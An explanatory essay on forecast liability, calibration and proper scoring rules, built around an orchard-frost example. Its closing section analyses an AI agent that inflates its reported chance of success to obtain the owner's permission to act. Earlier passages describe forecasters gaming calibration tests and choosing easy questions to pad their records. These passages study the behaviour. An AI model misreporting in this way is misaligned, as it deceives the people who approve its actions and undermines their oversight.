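# Who bears the risk when an AI system's forecast is wrong

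## What a forecast is and where its losses fall

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet, such as whether it will freeze tonight, whether a borrower will repay a loan, or who will win an election. People use forecasts to decide what to do, and a decision that rests on a wrong forecast can cost money. The person who loses the money is usually not the forecaster. Weather offices, credit rating agencies and bookmakers have long worked under this split, with very different rules about who pays. AI systems now produce forecasts on almost any subject, and they raise the same problem.

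A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 30% chance of frost tonight, while a deterministic forecast ("frost tonight") gives a single outcome and no measure of doubt. Weather services get their probabilities by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and counting how many runs produce the event. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, put an AI system of this kind into daily operation in July 2025. The system makes 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). If 15 of the 51 show a temperature below freezing, the chance of frost is about 29%, before any statistical correction.

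### The orchard owner's decision

Suppose an orchard owner must decide whether to protect trees in blossom from a possible frost tonight. A frost would cost the owner $10,000 in lost fruit. Running wind machines and heaters until morning costs $2,000, and for simplicity, assume it prevents all of the damage.

The standard rule for such cases, given by Palmer and Richardson (2014) in *Decisions, decisions…!*, is to act when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Here that is $2,000 divided by $10,000, or 20%. At a 20% chance of frost, an unprotected crop loses $2,000 on average, the same as the cost of protection. Protecting the crop therefore saves money on average only when the chance of frost is above 20%.

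The sums at stake in real orchards are large. Katz, Murphy and Winkler studied the Yakima Valley, a major apple region in Washington State, in 1982. According to *Frost forecasting and monitoring*, a handbook chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, they estimated that the frost forecasts of the 1970s were worth 34% of the value of apple production, compared with having only historical averages. Perfect forecasts would have been worth 52%. Baquet, Halter and Conklin had earlier estimated, in *The Value of Frost Forecasting* (1976), that the government's forecasts were worth $5.39 per acre per day and perfect ones $8.57.

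### Forecasts and advice

The advice "Protect the crop tonight" combines a forecast with a judgement about costs that the person receiving it may not share. Suppose a neighbour with older equipment pays $4,000 for a night's protection against the same $10,000 loss, which makes the neighbour's threshold 40%. Given a forecast of 30%, the owner will rightly protect the crop and the neighbour will rightly not. The advice to protect is good for the owner but bad for the neighbour.

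In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) prove that when the people receiving a forecast differ in ways the forecaster cannot observe, accurate probabilities lead to better outcomes than any yes-or-no message built from them. Their example is a 30% chance that the first rains of the monsoon will give way to a dry spell. A farmer with nothing else to live on may find planting too risky at that probability, while one with an income from outside agriculture may go ahead.

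*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) reviews experiments in which people given accurate probabilities made better weather decisions and trusted the forecasts more. These results count against the usual objection that ordinary people cannot use probabilities. Wording also matters. In one experiment, participants deciding whether to post a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when given the chance of winds above 20 knots and many more when given the chance of winds below it, although the information was the same.

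Forecasts and advice often arrive together. *Weather with AgWeatherNet* (Khot, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a page in Washington State University's frost service for growers that shows temperature forecasts for the next 36 hours beside a short advisory. If the air is at or below freezing five feet above the ground but warmer than that at thirty feet, the advisory reads "Mixing could help", because a wind machine can pull the warmer air down. This advice is about physics, and the grower still decides whether the fuel is worth buying.

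The form of a forecast affects blame as well as usefulness. Raftery observes that decision-makers may want to push responsibility onto the forecaster, and that this is easier when the forecast is a single number than when it is a range or a probability. An owner who hears "no need to protect tonight" can fairly say that somebody else made the choice, while one who hears "30%" has made it personally.

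### AI systems now give both

A general chatbot will answer both "What is the chance of frost in my valley tonight?" and "Should I run the wind machines?" *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains that researchers usually get a probability from a language model, the kind of AI behind such chatbots, by asking it for one. In 2025 data on ChatGPT, users sought advice or information in 49% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

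The forecasts are also good enough for people to act on. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It extrapolated the human results from predictions made in 2024. A contest with new human forecasts produced a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Most of these AI systems are specialised, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

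The change has gone further in weather forecasting. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that its AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based system for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, built partly on AI models by Aitken and colleagues. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes how farmers in the state of Telangana can now get AI-based monsoon advisories over WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images.

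### Developer, deployer, user and third party

Four parties can be involved when an AI model's frost forecast is wrong and an orchard freezes. The developer is the firm that trains the model. The deployer, such as a farm-software company with a frost app, offers the model's forecasts or advice to the public under its own name. The user is the person or firm that acts on the forecast, in this case the orchard owner. An affected third party, such as a packing house that expected to pack the fruit, neither issues the forecast nor acts on it but still loses money.

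The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that examines how English law applies to new technology, described a similar supply chain in its draft statement on harm caused by AI. Robolawyer (2026), a website that summarised the draft for start-ups, points out that one firm can hold two positions in the chain, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do by both training models and running chat services. The word "provider" covers whoever issues the forecast, whether the developer, the deployer or both.

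The developer, the deployer or the owner can each cause a wrong forecast. The developer's model may be overconfident, the deployer may have connected it to a faulty weather station, or the owner may have entered the wrong valley.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two qualities of a probability forecast matter to the owner. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about one in ten nights given a 10% chance of frost will freeze. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate nights that freeze from nights that do not.

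A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. Suppose that over several seasons there are 150 spring nights with a 10% chance of frost and 50 with a 30% chance, which makes about 30 frosts in all. A service that gives 15% every night is perfectly calibrated, since 30 frosts in 200 nights is 15%, but it has no discrimination, and the owner never protects. A second service gives 5% on the safer nights and 15% on the riskier ones. It separates the nights as well as any service could, but its numbers are half what they should be, and the owner still never protects. With either service the owner loses about $300,000. A service that gave 10% and 30% would lead the owner to protect on the 50 riskier nights, and the total cost would be about $250,000.

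Some popular measures miss poor calibration. The meteorologist Glahn (2004) criticised the heavy use of the ROC curve, a standard measure of discrimination, because poorly calibrated forecasts can do as well on it as calibrated ones. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination. AI forecasts can be poorly calibrated. Aitken and colleagues found that one AI weather model gave overconfident probabilities for the monsoon's arrival until they corrected it against past records. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* tests a similar correction for language models, in which a small extra model adjusts the probabilities after the main model has produced them. It generally improved both calibration and discrimination. Such a correction does not require retraining the main model, so a deployer could plausibly make it without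 the developer's help.

Calibration also depends on the information a forecast uses. In one part of India, the historical chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June is 9%. That figure is correct over all years, but in most years the rains have already come by then. For a farmer still waiting for the monsoon on 26 June, Aitken and colleagues put the chance at 42%.

### Two kinds of loss

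Now suppose the true chance of frost is 30% but the owner's AI system forecasts 10%, so the owner does not protect. The average loss is $3,000 instead of $2,000, so the bad forecast has cost the owner $1,000. An error in the other direction costs the same amount, but the money goes on fuel.

| True chance of frost | Forecast | What the owner does | Average cost | Average cost with a correct forecast |
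|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Protects | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 30% | 10% | Does not protect | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 10% | 10% | Does not protect | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | 30% | Protects | $2,000 | $1,000 |

When the true chance of frost is 10% and the system gives 10%, the owner is right not to protect the blossom. Frost still comes on one such night in ten, and the owner then loses $10,000 even though the forecast was correct. To the owner, that night looks the same as one when the system was wrong.

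One night's outcome is therefore weak evidence of how good the forecast was. Aitken and colleagues likewise argue that one season's yields or profits cannot, in general, show whether a forecast was worth having, because the season is only one of many that might have happened. Even a bad forecast often does no visible harm. If the system gives a 10% chance of frost when the true chance is 30%, there is still no frost on seven of every ten nights, and on each of those nights the owner saves $2,000 by luck.

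A bad forecast therefore causes only part of the loss that follows it. If the forecast is 10% on 100 nights when the true chance of frost is 30%, about 30 frosts cost the owner $300,000. With correct forecasts, the owner would have spent $200,000 on protection, so the bad forecasts caused only the additional $100,000.

### Where the loss stays

A loss stays with whoever suffers it unless a contract or a legal duty moves it to someone else. The UK taskforce restated this rule for AI in its final statement of July 2026. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its wording, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The rule applies where nobody is at fault, outside a narrow set of defective physical products. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, adds that a contract can provide otherwise. Contracts and notices often confirm the default rule. For example, the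 ECMWF newsletter in which Palmer and Richardson explain how to act on a forecast ends with a notice that the centre "accepts no liability for error or omission".

The orchard owner therefore initially bears the whole $10,000, whether the forecast was good or bad. The provider may know that its system is overconfident, but the loss will not appear in its own accounts. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates three meanings of "good": the forecast matches what the forecaster really believes, it matches what then happens, and it benefits the person who uses it. Under the default rule, the provider controls whether the forecast matches its beliefs, but the user bears the consequences of relying on it.

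A provider can share the loss in four ways. It can have its own stake in the outcome, as a bookmaker does when it offers odds and has to pay the winners. Its fee can depend on how well its forecasts turn out. Its reputation and future sales can suffer if customers can see its record. And a court can order it to pay damages where the law gives the injured party a claim.

Making a forecaster share losses is different from holding it accountable for calibration. If the frost service promises the owner $10,000 whenever frost follows a forecast below 20%, then on nights when it correctly gives a 10% chance, it will pay out $1,000 on average. The service has taken over the risk of the weather, as an insurer would, and will have to charge for that. If the service instead pays only when the nights it rated at 10% freeze much more often than one in ten over several seasons, the owner still bears the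 weather risk, and a single frost doesn't trigger a payment. But a service that keeps giving 10% when the true chance is 30% will eventually have to pay, though this may take a long time with one orchard, which sees only a few frosts each spring.

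## When a probability forecast counts as wrong

An orchard owner whose blossom freezes after a forecast of a 10% chance of frost will probably call the forecast wrong, which could mean any of four things. The owner may simply have been unlucky. The provider's forecasts may be miscalibrated, so that nights rated at 10% freeze far more often than one time in ten. The forecasts may discriminate poorly, giving much the same number on dangerous nights as on safe ones. Or the provider may have produced the number carelessly, for instance by relying on a weather station with a broken sensor.

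A probability forecast can be wrong in one sense but not in others. Frost sometimes occurs after a forecast that correctly gave it a 10% chance. Forecasts can also be well calibrated but discriminate poorly between nights with frost and nights without it. A service with a broken sensor may even give good forecasts for a week if the real temperature happens to stay near the faulty reading.

### The Brier score

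Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to check forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% forecast of frost therefore scores 0.01 on a night without frost and 0.81 on a night with one. Scores are averaged over many nights, and a lower average is better.

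If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. When the true chance of frost is 10%, the second term, which comes from luck, is 0.09, while a bad forecast of 30% adds only 0.04. One night's score therefore depends mostly on whether frost occurs.

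Over many nights, the score splits into three parts, as Murphy showed in 1973:

Brier score = outcome variance + miscalibration − resolution

Outcome variance is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all nights that freeze. Miscalibration is calculated by grouping the nights by the probability stated, then averaging over all nights the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group that froze. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, point out that a forecaster controls miscalibration and resolution but not the variance, which measures the difficulty of the forecasting task.

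The table applies this to the 200 spring nights described earlier, 150 with a 10% chance of frost and 50 with a 30% chance, assuming that frost came at exactly those rates (15 nights in each group).

| Service | Forecasts | Outcome variance | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Owner's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 15% every night | 0.1275 | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | $300,000 |
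| Halved | 5% or 15% | 0.1275 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.1275 | $300,000 |
| Accurate | 10% or 30% | 0.1275 | 0 | 0.0075 | 0.1200 | $250,000 |
| Perfect foresight | 0% or 100% | 0.1275 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0 | $60,000 |

The constant and halved services have the same Brier score, but an owner who learned to double the halved service's numbers would save $50,000. No similar adjustment helps with the constant service, because an owner who hears "15%" every night can either protect every night, for $400,000, or never protect, for $300,000.

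*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves a general version of this. Calibration error, measured by the user's own losses, equals the user's regret, which is the extra loss from taking each forecast at face value instead of choosing the best fixed response to it. The regret is $50,000 with the halved service and zero with the constant one. Regret is a natural measure of what miscalibration costs a user, but it leaves out whatever the user loses because the provider knows too little.

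A service that always forecasts the base rate gives no information about tonight in particular, but it scores well where frost is rare. If the base rate is 2%, forecasting 2% every night gives a Brier score of about 0.02. A low score alone therefore does not show that a model has learned anything from the question, so *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) compares AI forecasts with the base rate for the same category of event. Meteorologists use a skill score, which is the proportion by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of the base rate. The accurate service's skill score is only 6%, although it saves the owner $50,000.

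### How many nights a charge of miscalibration needs

Suppose the owner suspects that nights rated at 20% freeze more often than that. If the service is calibrated and the nights are independent, the share that freezes will fall within this band about 99% of the time:

f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

Here f is the stated probability and N is the number of nights that received it. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, used the band to decide which of that company's rain probabilities were miscalibrated. For 100 nights at 20%, the band is about ±10 percentage points, so 28 frosts would not be enough to show that the service's forecasts were miscalibrated. Narrowing the band to ±5 points takes about 425 nights.

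Large errors show up sooner. With 112 nights rated at 10%, the band is about ±7 points, and a service whose 10% nights really freeze 30% of the time will almost certainly fall outside it. But the evidence against a service that halves every probability is still marginal after several springs. The halved service had 15 frosts on the 150 nights it rated at 5%, and 15 on the 50 nights it rated at 15%. Both results are just outside the band, and one frost fewer in either group would have put that group inside.

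Poor discrimination can be harder to prove. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a 0.02 improvement in Brier score over market prices requires about 350 forecasts with known outcomes. Detecting a 0.01 improvement requires about four times as many. The accurate frost service's Brier score is better than the constant one's by 0.0075. A similar calculation, at the usual 5% significance level, shows that detecting this difference would take about 760 nights.

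Small samples also affect published comparisons of AI systems. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested AI models on 287 questions and sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten groups would show an average gap of about 6 points by chance. Chance could therefore explain GPT-6 Astra's gap, but probably not Claude Opus 5.5's.

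### Related, rare and distant events

The band is valid only if the outcomes are independent. A provider with fifty customers in one valley issues fifty forecasts a night, but the same cold air determines most of the outcomes. If the correlation between any two orchards is 0.5, the fifty outcomes carry about as much information as two independent ones. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by allowing one main question per family of events and at most two about any one area of conflict.

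When events are rare, there are few of them to count. For forecasts of 1%, a band of ±1 point takes about 660 cases, among which a calibrated provider expects fewer than seven events. But a forecast of 0% has a band of no width, so a single frost refutes it. Bickel and Kim give this as a good reason for forecasters to avoid 0% and 100%.

It takes years to build a record of forecasts about distant events. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts, on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Errors that large are easy to see once the ten years have passed.

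An AI provider may replace its model several times in ten years. Seven of the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with search tools had come out since the start of July 2026. The researchers used backtesting to avoid waiting for outcomes. They posed every question as of 1 July and let the models search only for material published earlier. Backtesting can give a new model hundreds of scored forecasts at once, but the searches may still reveal later information. In the tests that used only web search, the researchers' filter withheld 16% of the pages it checked.

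### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Even with more data, a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing useful. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

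The second forecaster knows the base rate, but Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed that a forecaster can be well calibrated without it. They treated forecasting as a game against an opponent, called Nature, who picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can make it badly calibrated by sending no frost whenever the rule gives 50% or more, and frost whenever it gives less. But with the right method of choosing forecasts partly at random, the forecaster's calibration error will almost certainly become as small as one likes in the long run, on any sequence of outcomes.

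The 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra gives a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated with no knowledge of the weather. The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent had to announce a strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could calculate the chance of frost each night, round it slightly and state it, and would end up nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, if the forecaster can do this against every announced strategy, then some randomised forecasting strategy does equally well against all of them unannounced.

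Sandroni's *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003) extended the result to any test that ends after a finite number of forecasts and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would very probably pass. A forecaster who doesn't know those probabilities, but knows how the test works, can pass it with the same high probability, whatever happens. Shmaya later proved a similar result without requiring the test to end, for essentially any test that uses only a single forecaster's predictions and the outcomes.

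Later researchers found ways around these results, and the 2011 survey describes several of them. If the tester can assume that the weather follows patterns a forecaster could learn from data, there is a test that ignorant forecasters cannot pass. A test can also rely on limits on the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task that researchers think probably has no efficient method.

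Comparing forecasts is more practical for an orchard owner. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters is informed and the other isn't, a simple test based on reputation can tell which is which within a fixed time. The owner could similarly compare a frost service's Brier score with a competitor's, or with the score from always forecasting the base rate, on the same nights. A forecaster can achieve calibration by randomising, but this doesn't guarantee any resolution.

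A calibration test can also give an informed provider a reason to issue worse forecasts. Suppose a service has rated 50 nights at 10% and 8 of them froze, a rate of 16%. If it also gives 10% on the next 30 mild nights, when it knows that frost is practically impossible, its record becomes 8 frosts in 80 nights, which is exactly 10%. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes this incentive to cancel old errors with deliberate new ones, and finds that one measure also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. The Brier score penalises the false forecasts, since each 10% scores 0.01 when an honest 0% would have scored 0.

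*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, under previously known calibration measures, a forecaster never scores worse by replacing all its forecasts with their average. The paper's alternative splits the forecasts into a low and a high group at a random cut-off, adds up the gaps between forecasts and outcomes in each group, and squares the two totals. Averaged over all cut-offs, the result is lowest, in expectation, for a forecaster who states the true probabilities.

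### Choosing the questions and the wording

A provider that chooses which questions to answer can improve its record without forecasting any better. Suppose the accurate frost service adds 800 summer nights to its record, forecasts a 0% chance of frost on each, and no frost occurs. Its Brier score falls from 0.12 to 0.024 and its skill score rises from 6% to about 18%, but the owner is no better off. Bickel and colleagues reduced this problem in their study of rain forecasts by scoring nine regions and two seasons separately.

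Missing forecasts create a similar difficulty. The US National Weather Service failed to post a four-day rain probability for the western region almost 97% of the time, so Bickel and colleagues left its four-day forecasts out of their comparison. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones, and the researchers scored each model only on the questions it answered.

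A forecaster who can choose when to predict and how far ahead can be accurate without knowing anything about what is being forecast. *A Theory of Selective Prediction* (Qiao and Valiant, 2019) studies a forecaster who watches a sequence of outcomes and must make one prediction of the average over a future stretch, choosing both when to predict and how long the stretch will be. A simple method is to pick a time and a length at random, watch one stretch, and predict that the next stretch of the same length will have the same average. On any sequence of 1,024 outcomes fixed in advance, the expected squared error is at most 0.1. The method works because a sequence cannot be erratic at every scale. If single outcomes are unpredictable, the averages of long stretches tend to be steady. The guarantee no longer holds if someone else fixes either the time or the length.

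One remedy is to fix the questions in advance and keep every answer. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system, each AI forecaster submits a coded fingerprint of its forecasts before a deadline and reveals the forecasts afterwards. A public ledger records both steps, so nobody can alter a forecast or delete a bad round. But because anyone can register, a firm could still enter twenty forecasters and advertise only the best.

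Vague wording also lets a provider deny that a forecast was wrong. "Frost in the valley tonight" might mean freezing air five feet above the ground or ice in the lowest field. A checkable frost forecast specifies the weather station, the height of the thermometer, the temperature that counts as frost and the hours covered. In Bickel and colleagues' data for October to March, measurable rain fell in about 22% of 12-hour windows and 31% of 24-hour ones. A constant forecast of 22% for "rain tomorrow" would therefore be calibrated if "tomorrow" meant 12 hours, but nine percentage points too low if it meant 24. Prediction markets have the same problem. Wang and colleagues matched 21 of their questions to contracts on the same events at Polymarket, an online prediction market, and 19 of the contracts used a different source for the outcome or a different rule for postponements.

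### What a payment, a regulator or a court can observe

The owner and the provider can tie a payment to forecasts and outcomes without anyone deciding what kind of error occurred. If they agree in advance on the event and the nights to be scored, they can base a fee on the Brier score, which mostly reflects luck on one night but is informative over hundreds. The score penalises both miscalibration and poor discrimination, both of which cost the owner money. Comparing it with the score from always forecasting the base rate also keeps a provider from paying merely because its region is hard to forecast.

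A regulator could test a provider's calibration by pooling forecasts from many valleys and several springs, which would give it a larger record than any single orchard has. It would also need to know when the provider had given no forecast. Poor discrimination would be harder to establish. A provider's record shows how well it distinguished frost nights from other nights, but not how well anyone could have, so the regulator would need a competitor's forecasts for the same nights.

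A court usually starts with one loss. A frost after a 10% forecast does not prove miscalibration or poor discrimination, but the court can examine the forecasting method without waiting for a long record. It might learn from logs that the deployer had used a broken sensor for a week, or that the developer knew its model was overconfident and did nothing. Wang and colleagues examined records of models' research in this way and found that several models had relied on a launch date circulating on social media over a newer official statement.

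But a poor method does not always produce a poor forecast. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question on average and still finished among the five most accurate models. Before awarding damages, a court would have to determine what a careful forecast would have been and whether the owner would have acted on it. If the broken sensor lowered the forecast from 15% to 10%, the owner would have left the crop unprotected either way, because both figures are below the 20% threshold.

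## Payment that rewards honest probabilities

If the owner pays the frost service partly by its score, the service will look for the forecast that earns it the most, which may not be the probability it believes. Brier wrote in 1950 that forecasters might start "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather.

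A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to state the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse on average. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea to at least 1952 and the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

### Why honesty minimises the Brier penalty

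Suppose the service believes the chance of frost is p and reports r. Weighting the Brier penalty for each outcome by its chance gives the split described earlier:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Only (r − p)² depends on the report, so the honest report is the best one.

Other reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the service pays the unsquared gap between report and outcome, the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)r. When p is below 50%, this grows with r, so the service pays least by reporting 0%. On a night with a 30% chance of frost, it would report no risk, and the owner would leave the crop unprotected.

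Each strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex curve, meaning one that bends upwards throughout, and each such curve gives a strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version of this. The curve shows the reward an honest forecaster expects at each belief. Each report corresponds to a straight line showing the expected reward for that report at each belief. The line touches the curve at that report and lies below it everywhere else. A service that believes 30% but reports 10% expects the reward on the 10% line at 30%, which is less than the curve gives there. For the Brier score, with belief p and report r, the curve is −p(1 − p) and the gap between curve and line is (r − p)².

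The owner can add a fixed fee or multiply the penalty by any positive number without changing the best report, but a bonus for passing a threshold does change it. For this reason, MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score. Suppose the service earns a bonus on any night when its Brier score is below 0.05. If it honestly reports a 30% chance of frost, it never earns the bonus, because its best possible score is 0.09, but by reporting 20% it would earn the bonus on every frost-free night.

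Skill scores are also generally improper, although Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from gaming them becomes negligible over many forecasts. The owner can avoid the problem by subtracting the base-rate forecast's score instead of dividing by it.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score charges the forecaster the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

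| Forecast chance of frost | Brier penalty if frost comes | Logarithmic penalty if frost comes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, reporting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds as much to the average penalty as reporting 49.1% when it is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 87 times as much as the second. The logarithmic score therefore suits rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% may decide whether anyone prepares.

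A proper rule can also penalize missed events more than false alarms, as long as it penalizes false alarms to some degree. MacKay describes one for earthquakes in which the forecaster always gives up a share of the usual payment equal to the stated probability. If an earthquake comes, the forecaster also loses the payment multiplied by minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A forecast of one in ten costs a tenth of the payment every time, plus 2.3 payments if there is an earthquake. After a forecast of one in a million, that extra loss would be 13.8 payments.

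This assumes that the forecaster cares only about its average score. In practice, a provider may profit from alarming people, want the user to make a particular decision, or change the outcome by forecasting it. It may also be unable to pay the penalty, be unwilling to do the work, or care more about beating its rivals than about its own score.

### A gain from alarming forecasts

Suppose the frost service sells advertising for heater fuel in its app and earns g × r from it, so a higher stated chance of frost brings in more money. The owner charges the service b times its Brier score. The service's expected profit, apart from its fixed fee, is:

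g × r − b(r − p)² − b × p(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. Raising r increases revenue at the rate g and the expected penalty at the rate 2b(r − p), where b sets the size of the penalty. The forecaster therefore earns the most by reporting r = p + g/(2b), up to a maximum of 100%. With g = $20 and b = $100, every report is 10 percentage points too high, except where that would pass 100%.

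On a night with a 15% chance of frost, the service tells the owner the chance is 25%. The owner then spends $2,000 on protection, when leaving the crop alone would have cost $1,500 on average. Overstating the risk costs the owner $500 on average, while the service expects to gain $1 because it earns $2 more from advertising and expects to pay $1 more in penalties.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that one published number is enough to correct every report under the Brier penalty, because the penalty shifts them all by the same amount. An owner who knows about the 10 points can subtract them. Under the logarithmic score, the correction is harder because the shift depends on the belief and is largest for probabilities near 50%.

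An owner who doesn't know g has to learn the shift from the service's record, which takes many nights if the shift is small. Raising b is quicker, and at b = $1,000 the inflation falls to one point.

### When the forecast triggers a decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies a forecaster who cares what the user decides. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low and rent a banquet hall if it is high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback, but only if the forecast moves the mayor from the park to the hall.

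This distorts the reports differently from the advertising. Suppose the frost service earns a $1 commission whenever the owner protects the crop, and b is still $100. Raising a report from 12% to just above 20% costs the service about $0.64 in expected penalties, which is less than the commission, but raising one from 8% costs about $1.44, which is more. The service therefore reports just over 20% for every night when the chance of frost is between 10% and 20%, and the owner cannot recover the original numbers by subtracting a constant.

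Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. In this example, the owner would deduct $1 whenever the crop is protected. Boutilier proves that only payments of this form make honesty the forecaster's best policy. The forecaster must know that the deduction will match the decision, but does not need to know the owner's threshold beforehand.

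The deduction may leave the forecaster worse off than if it had stayed silent, in which case it will refuse to take part. To rule this out completely, the owner may have to pay as much as the forecaster would have gained from its favourite decision. Boutilier therefore suggests choosing forecasters whose interests are close to the user's or whose stakes are small. If the owner knows the forecaster's gain from each decision only to within $1, a suitable rule can still limit the profit from lying to $1. Most of the remaining incentive to lie is near the threshold, where the owner loses little from a wrong decision.

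Lovén and Tarkoma consider an AI agent that reports the probability that a proposed action will succeed. The user cannot deduct money from the agent, because it has none. Training has already fixed how much weight the agent gives to accuracy and to getting permission to act, so the user can choose only which reports to approve.

Suppose an AI agent asks the orchard owner for permission to leave the wind machines off tonight, and reports the probability of a frost-free night. The owner runs them when the chance of frost is above 20%, so permission makes sense only when the agent believes a frost-free night is at least 80% likely. Permission is worth 0.01 to the agent on the Brier score's scale.

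If the owner approves every report of 0.8 or more, an agent that believes 0.75 will report 0.8, because the lie costs it (0.8 − 0.75)² = 0.0025 and permission is worth 0.01. Any agent with a belief above 0.7 will get permission. To exclude agents with beliefs below 0.8, the owner should set the bar at 0.9, because an agent that believes 0.8 would lose (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 by reporting 0.9, which equals the value of permission.

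| Agent's belief | Report with the bar at 0.8 | Owner's decision | Report with the bar at 0.9 | Owner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | Refuses | 0.65 | Refuses |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | Approves | 0.75 | Refuses |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | Approves | 0.90 | Approves |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Approves | 0.95 | Approves |

With the bar at 0.9, the owner makes every decision correctly, as if the agent's beliefs were visible. But agents with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 all report 0.9. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict between correct decisions and honest reports is unavoidable. An approval rule distorts reports unless it ignores them, and a rule that ignores them cannot separate good requests from bad ones. The best rule for the user therefore makes the agent's reports miscalibrated.

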